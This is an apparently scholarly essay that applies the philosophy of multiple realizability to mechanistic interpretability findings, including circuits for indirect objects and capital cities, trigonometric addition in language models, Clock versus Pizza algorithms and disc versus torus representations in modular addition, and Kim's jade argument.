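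Circuit size can also fluctuate during training. In the second half of the seed-21 model's training, He and colleagues found that the best pair of heads succeeded 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% of the time at successive checkpoints. With a threshold of 95%, the circuit size went from two heads to three and back to two, while task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. These changes in size do not show that the network switched algorithms twice.

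### Larger and smaller models of one family

Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters identify indirect objects through the same main steps. The circuits differed slightly. For example, the smallest of these models had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. Models of different sizes also learned the tasks after similar amounts of training. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and number of components, depending on the task.

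He et al. found a different pattern when they tested how models recall capital cities. They gave a model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and swapped the outputs of some heads at the last token with those from a prompt about another country. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, each at least 99.9% accurate on the task.

Establishing an exact circuit size requires finding one set of heads of that size that is enough and ruling out every smaller set. For the 3-billion-parameter model, ruling out smaller sets meant testing all 165,600 pairs of heads, which took about 331,000 interventions. At a threshold of 0.9, the circuit has exactly three heads in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, two in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 3-billion-parameter model.

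The successful sets worked in 97–98% of further trials, and the middle model also needs one head fewer than the other two at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, so this difference isn't due to a set falling just short of the threshold. The three models might still use the same method, spread differently across their heads.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether circuits grow with the model because they measured different things. Tigges and colleagues counted the components that together keep at least 80% of a model's performance without the rest, while He and colleagues counted only the heads needed to redirect the answer. This difference is also why GPT-2 small can have a circuit of 26 heads by one measure and three by another. A larger model might use more components to prepare an answer and still pass it through two or three heads at the end.

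In many other cases, He and colleagues could establish only a range for the circuit size. For indirect objects, it is between three and six heads at 0.9 in the 3-billion-parameter model and between two and seven in a 7.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the sizes differ.

### How different language models do arithmetic

Models from different families usually differ in training data and architectural details as well as in seed. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three such models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

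They found that Llama is not alone in placing numbers on circles. All three models do so, and also place them along a line. With one circle, this gives a helix, like a number line wound into a spring. For a circle with period T, the position of the number a is

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

The periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. A model can find the last digit of a sum by adding two angles on the circle with period 10, much as moving a clock's hand six hours on from eight o'clock gives two. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm.

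In GPT-J, they found that a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring information about both numbers to the last token. Blocks of neurons in layers 14–18 combine this information into a representation of the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, they took a run with the wrong first number and patched in the representation of the right one. Copying all the activations at the best layer raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34, and copying only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order didn't have this effect.

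The evidence that all three models share this representation is stronger than the evidence that they share the algorithm. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how individual parts carry out the Clock algorithm. In Pythia and Llama, they showed only that the numbers and their sum fit a helix, and inferred the algorithm from that. Llama also adds more accurately, getting 98.0% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. If being able to add requires 95% accuracy, only Llama has the capability, even if all three use the same algorithm.

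*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) offers the rival "bag of heuristics" account, in which particular neurons carry out simple rules, such as one classified as responding to results between 4 and 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark followed this paper in choosing their models, so the disagreement is mostly about how to describe similar networks, not about whether some models use clocks and others use heuristics. The descriptions may even be compatible, since a neuron that responds to every multiple of five looks like a heuristic when studied alone but could also help read a position on the circle with period 5.

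The same arithmetic heuristics seem to recur across models in a family. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sorted neurons in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by what they respond to, such as a range of values or a remainder, and then compared sums written in symbols, words and code. In all three models, neurons largely kept their heuristics across these forms, although agreement was harder to reach when the exact type of heuristic had to match.

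*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found another similarity between networks. In five language models, the circuits for arithmetic were largely separate from those for language. Even the circuits for parsing sentences and for parsing arithmetic expressions transferred poorly to each other's task. This is weak evidence for a shared realizer, because models with this separation could still add by different methods.

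### When the task leaves a choice of method

Experiments with models trained from scratch help explain when networks will develop similar representations. *Convergent Evolution* trained transformers with 300 million parameters to add numbers of varying lengths. The models read up to three digits as a single token. When every number fit in one token, the representations varied with the optimizer and the seed. With AdamW, the model from one seed learned a general method for adding, while the model from the other only memorized the training examples.

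When the numbers had up to nine digits, training with two different optimizers led to the same circular structure. With numbers this long, the model had to produce the sum in chunks of three digits. To get a chunk right, it had to add two input chunks and any carried 1, then keep only the remainder after division by 1,000. Circles are well suited to representing remainders, so the task favors a circular structure. A sum that fits into one token doesn't require the model to compute a remainder in this way.

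What the models represented also depended on the number base. Models that learned to add in base 10 represented remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and those that learned in base 15 represented remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the researchers found no such structure using simple tests. According to them, a model can break the problem into smaller ones in bases 10 and 15 because each number splits into two smaller factors with no common divisor above 1, but 16 can't be split this way.

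Two networks are therefore more likely to share a representation if the task and the form of the data leave few alternatives. This means results for one capability may not hold for another. For example, agreement on long addition doesn't tell us how much models will agree on a task with many good solutions.

Models may also share only some aspects of a mechanism. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models on two programming languages. Both models had circuits for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts in different layers, and the circuits built up differently across the layers. A comparison of only two models can't show which difference in their design or training was responsible.

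Shared components can also mislead. In GPT-2 Medium, 78% of the heads in the circuit for indirect objects are also in the circuit for a task about coloured objects. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which cites this result, found that unrelated tasks share components too. Researchers who find similar components in two networks should therefore check whether those components would appear for any task.

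### Transformers and other architectures

A transformer can access every earlier token through attention, while a state-space model such as Mamba processes the text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. If two designs this different share a realizer, the structure type can be very wide.

*Towards Universality* (2024) compared Mamba and transformers using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that redescribe activations as combinations of a few features. It found many similar features in the two designs, as well as closely analogous circuits for induction, the ability to continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it.

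*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports less sharing between architectures. Activations in Mamba and a transformer had a similarity of 0.78, but their functional similarity was only 0.23, and only 5% of features transferred from one architecture to the other. This result and the earlier one on induction can both be correct. Induction is a narrow task with an obvious solution, so networks are likely to have a common circuit for it, and features that look alike may still play different roles in the rest of the network.

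*Convergent Evolution* has the clearest example of a superficial similarity. The researchers trained several architectures on the same text and looked at how they represented the numbers from 0 to 999. Every architecture showed patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10. So did a count of how often each number occurred in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

The researchers then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from its representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 for remainders after division by 10, and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, scored 78. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored no better than chance, even though its period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's. The researchers proved mathematically that this can happen when the average representation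 differs between, for example, numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4, which produces the pattern, but the individual numbers are so scattered that the two groups overlap.

The LSTM began to learn usable remainders after the researchers made a small change to its design, adding connections that carry each layer's input past the layer, as in transformers. A structure type for this part of arithmetic might therefore include transformers and some recurrent networks, depending on whether they have these connections, which standard LSTMs lack.

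### Do representations converge as models improve?

The broadest claim about sharing is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of data, such as text or images. If this were true of the representations behind a capability, structure types might become wider as AI improves.

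Researchers can't compare the activations of two models number by number, because each model has its own axes. Instead, they give both models the same items and compare how the items relate to one another in each model. Global measures compare the whole arrangement, including items that are far apart. Local measures compare only each item's nearest neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found two problems with such comparisons. Wider models, which use more numbers for each activation, can get higher similarity scores by chance. Deeper models have more layers, so researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more chances to find a high score. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by calculating the scores expected by chance, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, but models still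 increasingly agreed about which items are neighbours.

They see this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it, since models that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

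*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the further inference that, because models' representations are similar, they all represent a single reality. It suggests strengthening the hypothesis by examining how models use their representations in tasks. Functional reduction also needs evidence of use, because a realizer has to produce the effects in the capability's definition, and a representation is only part of what produces them. Two models could both place 14 next to 24 but use that information differently when they add.

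### The size of the models in these studies

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Tigges and colleagues examined circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, He and colleagues in models with up to 7.6 billion, and Kantamneni and Tegmark in models with up to about 8 billion. *Convergent Evolution* included models with up to 671 billion parameters and found usable remainders in their representations of numbers. But it examined only the representations these models start their calculations from, so it didn't establish how they add.

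Developers generally don't publish the sizes of the strongest models of 2026. If those models have at least 671 billion parameters, they are more than 80 times as large as any model in which these studies traced a circuit or an algorithm. The strongest models can also do much harder tasks. Tigges and colleagues warn that tasks too hard for small models may allow a greater variety of algorithms. If so, the agreement they found on simple tasks might not extend to harder ones.

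## When two mechanisms count as two realizers: the case of modular addition

Two networks can use different numbers of attention heads for the same step, so a difference between circuits doesn't always mean that a capability has two realizers. We need a way to decide which differences matter. Researchers have debated this in unusual detail for modular addition, a task so simple that they can write the proposed mechanisms as formulas and train and compare hundreds of networks.

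### Adding angles or adding vectors

In modular addition, counting starts again from 0 at a fixed number called the modulus. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each network received two numbers from 0 to 58 and produced a logit for each of the 59 possible answers.

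Many of these networks placed the numbers on circles, as Llama-3.1-8B does. If we describe a circle by its frequency f instead of its period, the number a has the position

(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

where n is the modulus. With n = 12 and f = 1, this is an ordinary clock face. With f = 5, each number is five hours further round than the one before. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

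Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that a similar transformer used the Clock algorithm, the same one that Kantamneni and Tegmark traced in GPT-J. It adds the two angles, which gives the position of the sum:

(cos(2πf(a+b)/n), sin(2πf(a+b)/n))

To calculate cos(u + v), a network has to multiply coordinates, because cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. Attention can do this. The network then gives each candidate answer c a logit of cos(2πf(a+b−c)/n), which is highest when c is the right answer.

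The Pizza algorithm instead adds the two embedding vectors, which are the lists of numbers that represent a and b inside the network:

(cos(2πfa/n) + cos(2πfb/n), sin(2πfa/n) + sin(2πfb/n))

Half of this vector is the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 in the direction of 1. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and 1 and 7 are at opposite ends of a line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, so a network can compute the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

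The Pizza doesn't require multiplication. It needs only absolute values, which make the two ends of a line equivalent, and ordinary neurons can compute these because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the two original angles, give or take half a turn, so the network also has to double it. It can do so approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The logit for an answer c is then about

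|cos(πf(a−b)/n)| × cos(2πf(a+b−c)/n)

This is the Clock's formula with an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 8 and 6 on a clock face, the factor is 0.87. For 4 and 10, which are opposite each other, it is 0, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some are close enough that the factor is nearly 0. The network can still get these sums right by using other circles, on which the two numbers aren't nearly opposite.

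### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers in detail. Model A had constant attention, so it always gave the same weight to every position. Model B had standard attention, which depends on the input. Both learned to add modulo 59, and both placed the numbers on circles.

One of the two metrics, **gradient symmetricity**, compares how small changes to each of the two embeddings affect a logit. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect, and the metric is 100%. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The metric was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

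The other metric, **distance irrelevance**, measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. The Pizza should have a low value because its extra factor depends on the difference. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regard values up to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher values as typical of the Clock.

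They also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. Model A's accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. For each of three circles in Model A, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

To see when networks learn each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with a mixture of constant and standard attention. Networks with little standard attention learned the Pizza and those with more learned the Clock, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed more standard attention to learn the Clock, probably because width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. All the networks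 got every test sum right, so a small change in design seemed to change the realizer without changing the capability.

These results left out most of the networks, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers had clearly circular embeddings. The rest showed lines or more complicated curves when plotted, which Zhong and colleagues took as signs of further algorithms. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) traces such curves to the choice of axes. In the networks it examined, a plot showed a circle if both axes had the same frequency and another curve if they didn't. A network could therefore appear to use a new algorithm just because the plot took each axis from a different circle.

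### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, suppose we want to add 45 and 56 modulo 91. Since 91 = 7 × 13, we can work with remainders after division by 7 and by 13:

- Modulo 7, the numbers are 3 and 0, so the sum is 3.
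- Modulo 13, the numbers are 6 and 4, so the sum is 10.

The numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. Those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so it is the answer. Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset.

This method doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. On Model A's circle with frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it 7 × 17 = 119 steps of 1/59 of a turn, which is two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn. The nearest neighbours of 10 are therefore 3 and 17, and {3, 10, 17} is an approximate coset.

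A single circle can't reliably distinguish the right answer from its neighbours. If the right answer is 10, the Clock formula with frequency 17 gives it a score of 1 and gives the wrong answer 17 a score of 0.994. But Model A also had a circle with frequency 3, on which 10 and 17 are far apart and 17 scores −0.62. Only the right answer scores highly on every circle, so it gets the highest total when the network adds the scores. Adding the scores picks out the right answer, as finding the number common to both lists does in the exact theorem.

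McCracken and colleagues trace this to what they call simple neurons. Before the nonlinear step, such a neuron has the value

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

where s and t are fixed numbers, or phases, that differ from neuron to neuron. The neuron is most active when a is close to s and b is close to t on its circle, and it then raises the logits of answers close to s + t.

They also estimated how many frequencies a network needs. If it has m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer's total score should beat every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

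m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a probability of one half and δ = π/e³ (about 0.156), the second term in the numerator is 0 and the denominator is 2, so the condition becomes m > ln n. For n = 59, ln n is about 4.08, so five frequencies should be enough, with a margin of at least 0.78. For a probability of 90%, the formula requires m > 5.69, so six frequencies.

The derivation relies on several approximations, and McCracken and colleagues don't know which values of δ and ρ best describe real networks. The formula gives a sufficient number of frequencies, not the minimum, so it is compatible with Model A's reliance on three main circles. More importantly, it predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. Logarithmic curves fit the results well in experiments with moduli up to several thousand, for both kinds of transformer and for networks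 without attention.

This is good evidence for a law that covers many networks, but weaker evidence that they share a mechanism. The derivation starts from scores of the form cos(2πf(a+b−c)/n) and doesn't depend on how a network produces them, so it would also apply to a network that multiplied coordinates. The evidence about simple neurons bears more directly on the mechanism. In most training set-ups, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons' activity with fitted waves of the predicted form without reducing accuracy. In transformers with more than one layer, they had to add terms in a + b to fit the later layers.

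One type of network, with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings, doesn't fit the algorithm as McCracken and colleagues define it. Their definition requires the number of frequencies to grow with the logarithm of the modulus, but these networks learn about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or trained embeddings reduces this to a handful, and they say they don't know why.

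### A disc in both architectures and a torus in another

In December 2025, much of the same team challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza more directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency and studied the shape that each group's activity formed over all pairs of inputs. They proved that for simple neurons the shape depends on the two phases:

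- If each neuron's phases are equal, the activity forms a disc. A point's position on the disc is the sum of the two embedding vectors, as in the Pizza.
- If the phases are independent, the activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring, which records the positions of a and b separately.

The Clock's circle can't occur in either case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They downloaded the original Models A and B and found discs in both. They also trained hundreds of new networks, including two types without attention. Networks that added the embeddings before the first layer had discs, while those that received them side by side had tori.

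To compare architectures, they recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly, then measured how much the distributions of these pairs differed, with 0 meaning identical. Networks with constant and standard attention differed by about 0.03, while each differed from the side-by-side networks by 0.17 or more.

They also retested the two metrics from Zhong and colleagues. Neither metric could always distinguish networks with constant attention from those with standard attention, but the distributions differed, especially for gradient symmetricity, where they describe the difference as very strong in their table. Some neurons in the networks with standard attention also responded partly to a + b directly, so attention was doing a little of the Clock's multiplication. The trained networks therefore seem to differ in degree, and much less than the two formulas do.

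The torus is harder to dismiss as a variant of the same mechanism. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that a disc is a linear projection of a torus, and suggest that networks universally learn either one shape or a projection of it. But this relation is weak, because a circle that records only a is also a projection of the torus, and a network that kept only this circle couldn't add. The shape also affects what a network does. Neurons that form a disc respond weakly to pairs of nearly opposite numbers, while those that form a torus respond about equally to all pairs.

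Work from 2026 supports the idea that the torus is a solution in its own right. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of simple neurons with independent phases adds correctly with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a related pattern in trained networks, where each neuron specializes in one frequency and its output phase matches the sum of its input phases. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that two designs with square waves instead of cosines also approach perfect accuracy as the network becomes wider. If we count realizers by the shape of the neurons' weights, these designs are different realizers from the cosine networks.

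### The parallel dispute about permutations

A similar dispute concerns permutations, or ways of reordering a list. Applying one permutation after another gives a third, and a network can learn to predict the third just as it can learn sums. Both tasks are examples of group multiplication.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks use one general method for all such tasks. As *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) describes it, the network represents each element by a matrix, combines the two matrices, and scores each candidate answer by how well it matches the result. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the method generalizes the Clock. Stander and colleagues (2024) then examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits that used cosets instead.

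For example, all permutations that move item 1 to place 3 form a coset. If one permutation moves item 1 to place 3, and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 2, then together they move item 1 to place 2. A network that tracks enough facts of this kind could work out the whole permutation without multiplying matrices.

McCracken and colleagues say this refutes the claim that the matrix method is universal, and they conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for all groups. They have a stake in this interpretation because it would extend their own account, and they admit that they haven't tested the many groups between the extremes of modular addition and permutations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still uses matrix representations to describe the algorithms that networks learn for group multiplication.

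The two descriptions also overlap. A permutation can be written as a matrix of 0s and 1s, where each 1 marks the place an item moves to. A single entry shows whether item 1 moves to place 3, and the permutations that move it there form a coset. The same weights could therefore look like part of a matrix or like a test for a coset. The accounts still differ on whether the network then multiplies the matrices.

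*Math for AI safety* adds that the matrices a network uses vary with the random seed. Even if all networks used the same general method, we could still count each choice of matrices as a new realizer, just as we could with each choice of frequencies in modular addition. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) points out that researchers knew the solutions to these tasks in advance. This helps them check a proposed circuit, but it may also lead them to describe what they find in terms of an algorithm they already know.

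### Matching the grain of role and realizer

Philosophers had a similar argument about brains. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) questioned whether mental states are multiply realized, based on how neuroscientists distinguish brain areas. In a 1999 version of the paper, they argued that supporters of multiple realization describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. A human and an octopus both count as being in pain because their behaviour is loosely similar, but small differences between their brain states are enough to make those states count as different realizers. Bechtel and Mundale claimed that mental and neural types match across species if we describe both at the same level of detail.

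The formulas for the Clock and the Pizza allow us to try this out. We can define the role by the right answers alone, or also include how the right answer's logit varies from pair to pair. We can describe the mechanism as combining scores from several circles, or specify how it combines the two numbers on each circle:

| | Mechanism: combines scores from several circles | Mechanism: adds angles or adds vectors |
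|---|---|---|
| **Role: right answers** | One role, one realizer | One role, two realizers |
| **Role: right answers and pattern of logits** | Two roles, one kind of mechanism | Two roles, one realizer each |

Multiple realization appears only when we describe the role coarsely and the mechanism finely, as Bechtel and Mundale would predict. But this doesn't make it an illusion. Even the coarse role is more precise than "being in pain", since it specifies the right answer to all 3,481 sums. We also have a good reason to describe the mechanism more finely than the role, because Kim's third step requires us to explain how the network gets those answers.

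It is also unclear what it would mean to match the grain. *What is "the grain problem"?* objects that we can make a psychological property finer in obvious steps, such as from vision to colour vision, but that biological realizers have no obvious equivalent steps. A network has a rough scale, from single neurons to groups of neurons that share a frequency to the whole network, but we have no criterion for deciding which of these levels is as fine as "gives the right answer".

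*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* gives another reason to doubt multiple realization in brains. The more complex and interconnected a function is, the fewer physical systems can perform it. The paper treats multiple realization as more plausible for very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because fewer properties of the system matter. Modular addition is a very specific capacity, so several realizers for it would tell us little about pain or reasoning in general.

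*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare mechanisms without first describing them. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour of interest. If a variant of one model resembles the other model about as closely as it resembles its own original, the two models probably work the same way. The resulting score is close to 1 when the mechanisms are the same and close to 0 when they differ.

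They tested this on networks they built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted its members. The score was high between variants of the same design, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On the task of identifying indirect objects, the score averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

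We would expect an intermediate score like 0.43 if there were no single right way to count. Sun and Toneva also tie their definition to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that a definition without one gives absurd results. We have to choose the level ourselves, and their method can then make the comparison more objective.

### Shapiro's dilemma and Couch's test

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that many supposed cases of multiple realization fail whether or not the mechanisms differ in relevant ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with two corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. The metals differ, but not in any way that matters for removing corks, so the corkscrews don't count as different realizations. If two mechanisms do differ in relevant ways, Shapiro thought that few interesting laws would apply to both, only "numbingly dull" ones such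 as that all mousetraps catch mice. We would then have little reason to group the mechanisms as one kind.

If networks with constant and standard attention both form discs, they are much like the two corkscrews, and we can treat them as having the same realizer. The torus is a better test because it differs from the disc in a property that matters for adding. Even so, two laws hold for both the disc and the torus, and they aren't dull, because we could not have guessed them from the definition of modular addition. In both, several frequencies together pick out an answer that one frequency can't isolate well, and the margin of the right answer should grow with the number of frequencies.

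Shapiro could reply that these laws hold because of what the disc and the torus have in common, so they are laws about a single realizer. That seems right, but it means the networks share some relevant properties and differ in others. Shapiro's dilemma is persuasive when two networks share nearly all the relevant properties or almost none, and much less persuasive in a mixed case like this one.

Ken Aizawa defends multiple realization with cases where a difference in one part of a system makes up for a difference in another, leaving the overall property exactly the same. The Pizza does something similar within one network. Each circle is unreliable for some pairs, but the other circles compensate, so the network gets the same answers as one whose circles are reliable for all pairs. Carl Gillett objected that Shapiro looks for the realizing properties in the whole object, whereas scientists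 usually explain a property of the whole by different properties of its parts. No single neuron adds, so Gillett's approach suits networks. It also implies that two networks can share an algorithm but have different realizers, if their neurons differ in relevant ways.

According to Mark Couch (2004), a defender of multiple realization has to establish that the physical states are of different types and that the functional properties are of the same type. Couch thought that primate and octopus eyes fail the functional claim because they differ in which light they respond to and how quickly. For the original Models A and B, the physical claim is in doubt, since the same kind of disc appears in both. For disc and torus networks, the physical claim is much stronger. The functional claim holds if the role covers only the right answers, but it fails if the role includes the pattern of logits, because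 the networks would then fill two finer roles, or functional sub-types. Couch regarded both claims as empirical, but experiments on these networks can measure how the logits vary without settling whether that variation belongs in the definition of adding.

### Is an abstract algorithm a realizer?

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. If the comparison is right, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. But we still have to decide whether that algorithm is what realizes the ability to add or just a more detailed description of it.

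McCracken and colleagues don't give a consistent answer. In an appendix, they use David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level), how it solves it (the algorithmic level), and how its physical parts carry out the solution. They place the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at the computational level, which would make it part of the role. Yet they also call it an algorithm and describe its steps.

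The second description is better, because a network could add correctly without following those steps, for example by storing all 3,481 answers. McCracken and colleagues also mention rare networks that use a single frequency, so they have no others to combine. Llama-3.1-8B is a more natural example, since it does sums about months by first adding in base ten. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, it reuses this mechanism for weekdays and hours, so it doesn't need a separate circle for each modulus.

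According to the summary in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), Zenon Pylyshyn counted two systems as weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. A network that stores the answers is only weakly equivalent to one that uses circles. Two networks that both follow the abstract algorithm have more in common, but they may still not be strongly equivalent if one relies on attention and the other doesn't. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* argues that AI needs a grade of equivalence between weak and strong, although its own proposal concerns features of intelligent processes in general.

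In Kim's terms, the abstract algorithm is best understood as a finer role. It requires some neurons to respond to approximate cosets and a later step to combine their contributions, but it doesn't specify the weights that do this. A realizer must be a property in the reduction base, which for a network consists of its weights and activations. Finding the abstract algorithm therefore narrows the search for a realizer but doesn't identify one.

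The simple neuron model is a better candidate because it describes the weights themselves. It also comes unusually close to providing the theoretical prediction that Kim wanted from a reduction. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that a wide enough network with weights of this form will add correctly, so we can predict this before observing any of its answers. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and independent phases, so it doesn't extend to deeper transformers or to Llama's method for months.

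Disc and torus networks have the same realizer if we take it to be simple neurons, but different ones if we also specify how the phases are related. We can ignore the phases when estimating how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. But to predict which sums it will get wrong after losing all but one of its circles, we need to know whether it has a disc or a torus.

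## Whether the general capability survives local reduction

Suppose researchers explain how disc networks, torus networks and Llama-3.1-8B each add. Each explanation is a local reduction and can be complete for its own kind of network. None of them explains adding in general, so it isn't obvious what "the ability to add" refers to. Kim approached the same question about pain by comparing pain with jade.

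### Why there are no laws about jade

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures, though people once believed it was one. "Jade is green" looks like a law, and it even applies to hypothetical cases, since if this ring were jade, it would be green. But Kim argued that it is really two laws, one that jadeite is green and one that nephrite is green.

This affects what counts as evidence. If geologists examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then learned from their records that every piece was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite. They should then no longer regard "jade is green" as well confirmed, even though every piece they examined was a green piece of jade.

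Kim concluded that "jade is green" is not projectible, meaning that its observed cases don't give us reason to expect the same of new ones. Some true generalizations don't need to be projectible. For example, you can establish that all the coins in your pocket are copper by checking each one. But a law covers cases nobody will ever check, so scientists must be able to project it from a sample.

If we could project generalizations about any disjunction, we could confirm almost anything. Block (1996) gives a medical example in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. Suppose that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus", so the same data would confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus. That generalization implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, which doesn't appear in the data.

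We can generalize about a kind even if we can describe it with an "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, but African emeralds are good evidence about the others because all emeralds are similar in the relevant ways. The two minerals called jade, jadeite and nephrite, differ in their microstructure, which determines many of a mineral's other properties. Kim thought pain was like jade in this respect. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, the cause is how human brains are wired. Martians with different wiring might feel pain without becoming anxious, and experiments on humans would give us no reason to expect otherwise.

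The same thing could happen with addition. Suppose testers find that a hundred networks that can add two-digit numbers can also add three-digit numbers, and conclude that any network with the first ability also has the second. They then discover that all hundred use the same general method. The next network has instead stored the answers to all 8,100 two-digit sums. It passes every test of two-digit addition, but the results from the first hundred are no evidence that it can add three-digit numbers.

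### The argument from causal powers

Besides the analogy with jade, Kim gave a direct argument that general mental states are not scientific kinds. It has four premises:

1. Things belong to the same scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers.
2. A mental state occurs in a system exactly when suitable physical conditions do, and laws about mental states hold because of laws about these conditions.
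3. Each instance of a mental state has the causal powers of its realizer (the Causal Inheritance Principle).
4. The realizers of a mental state in different structure types have different causal powers.

Kim inferred from these that instances of pain with different realizers belong to different kinds. Pain in general is then not a scientific kind, and each structure type has its own kind of pain.

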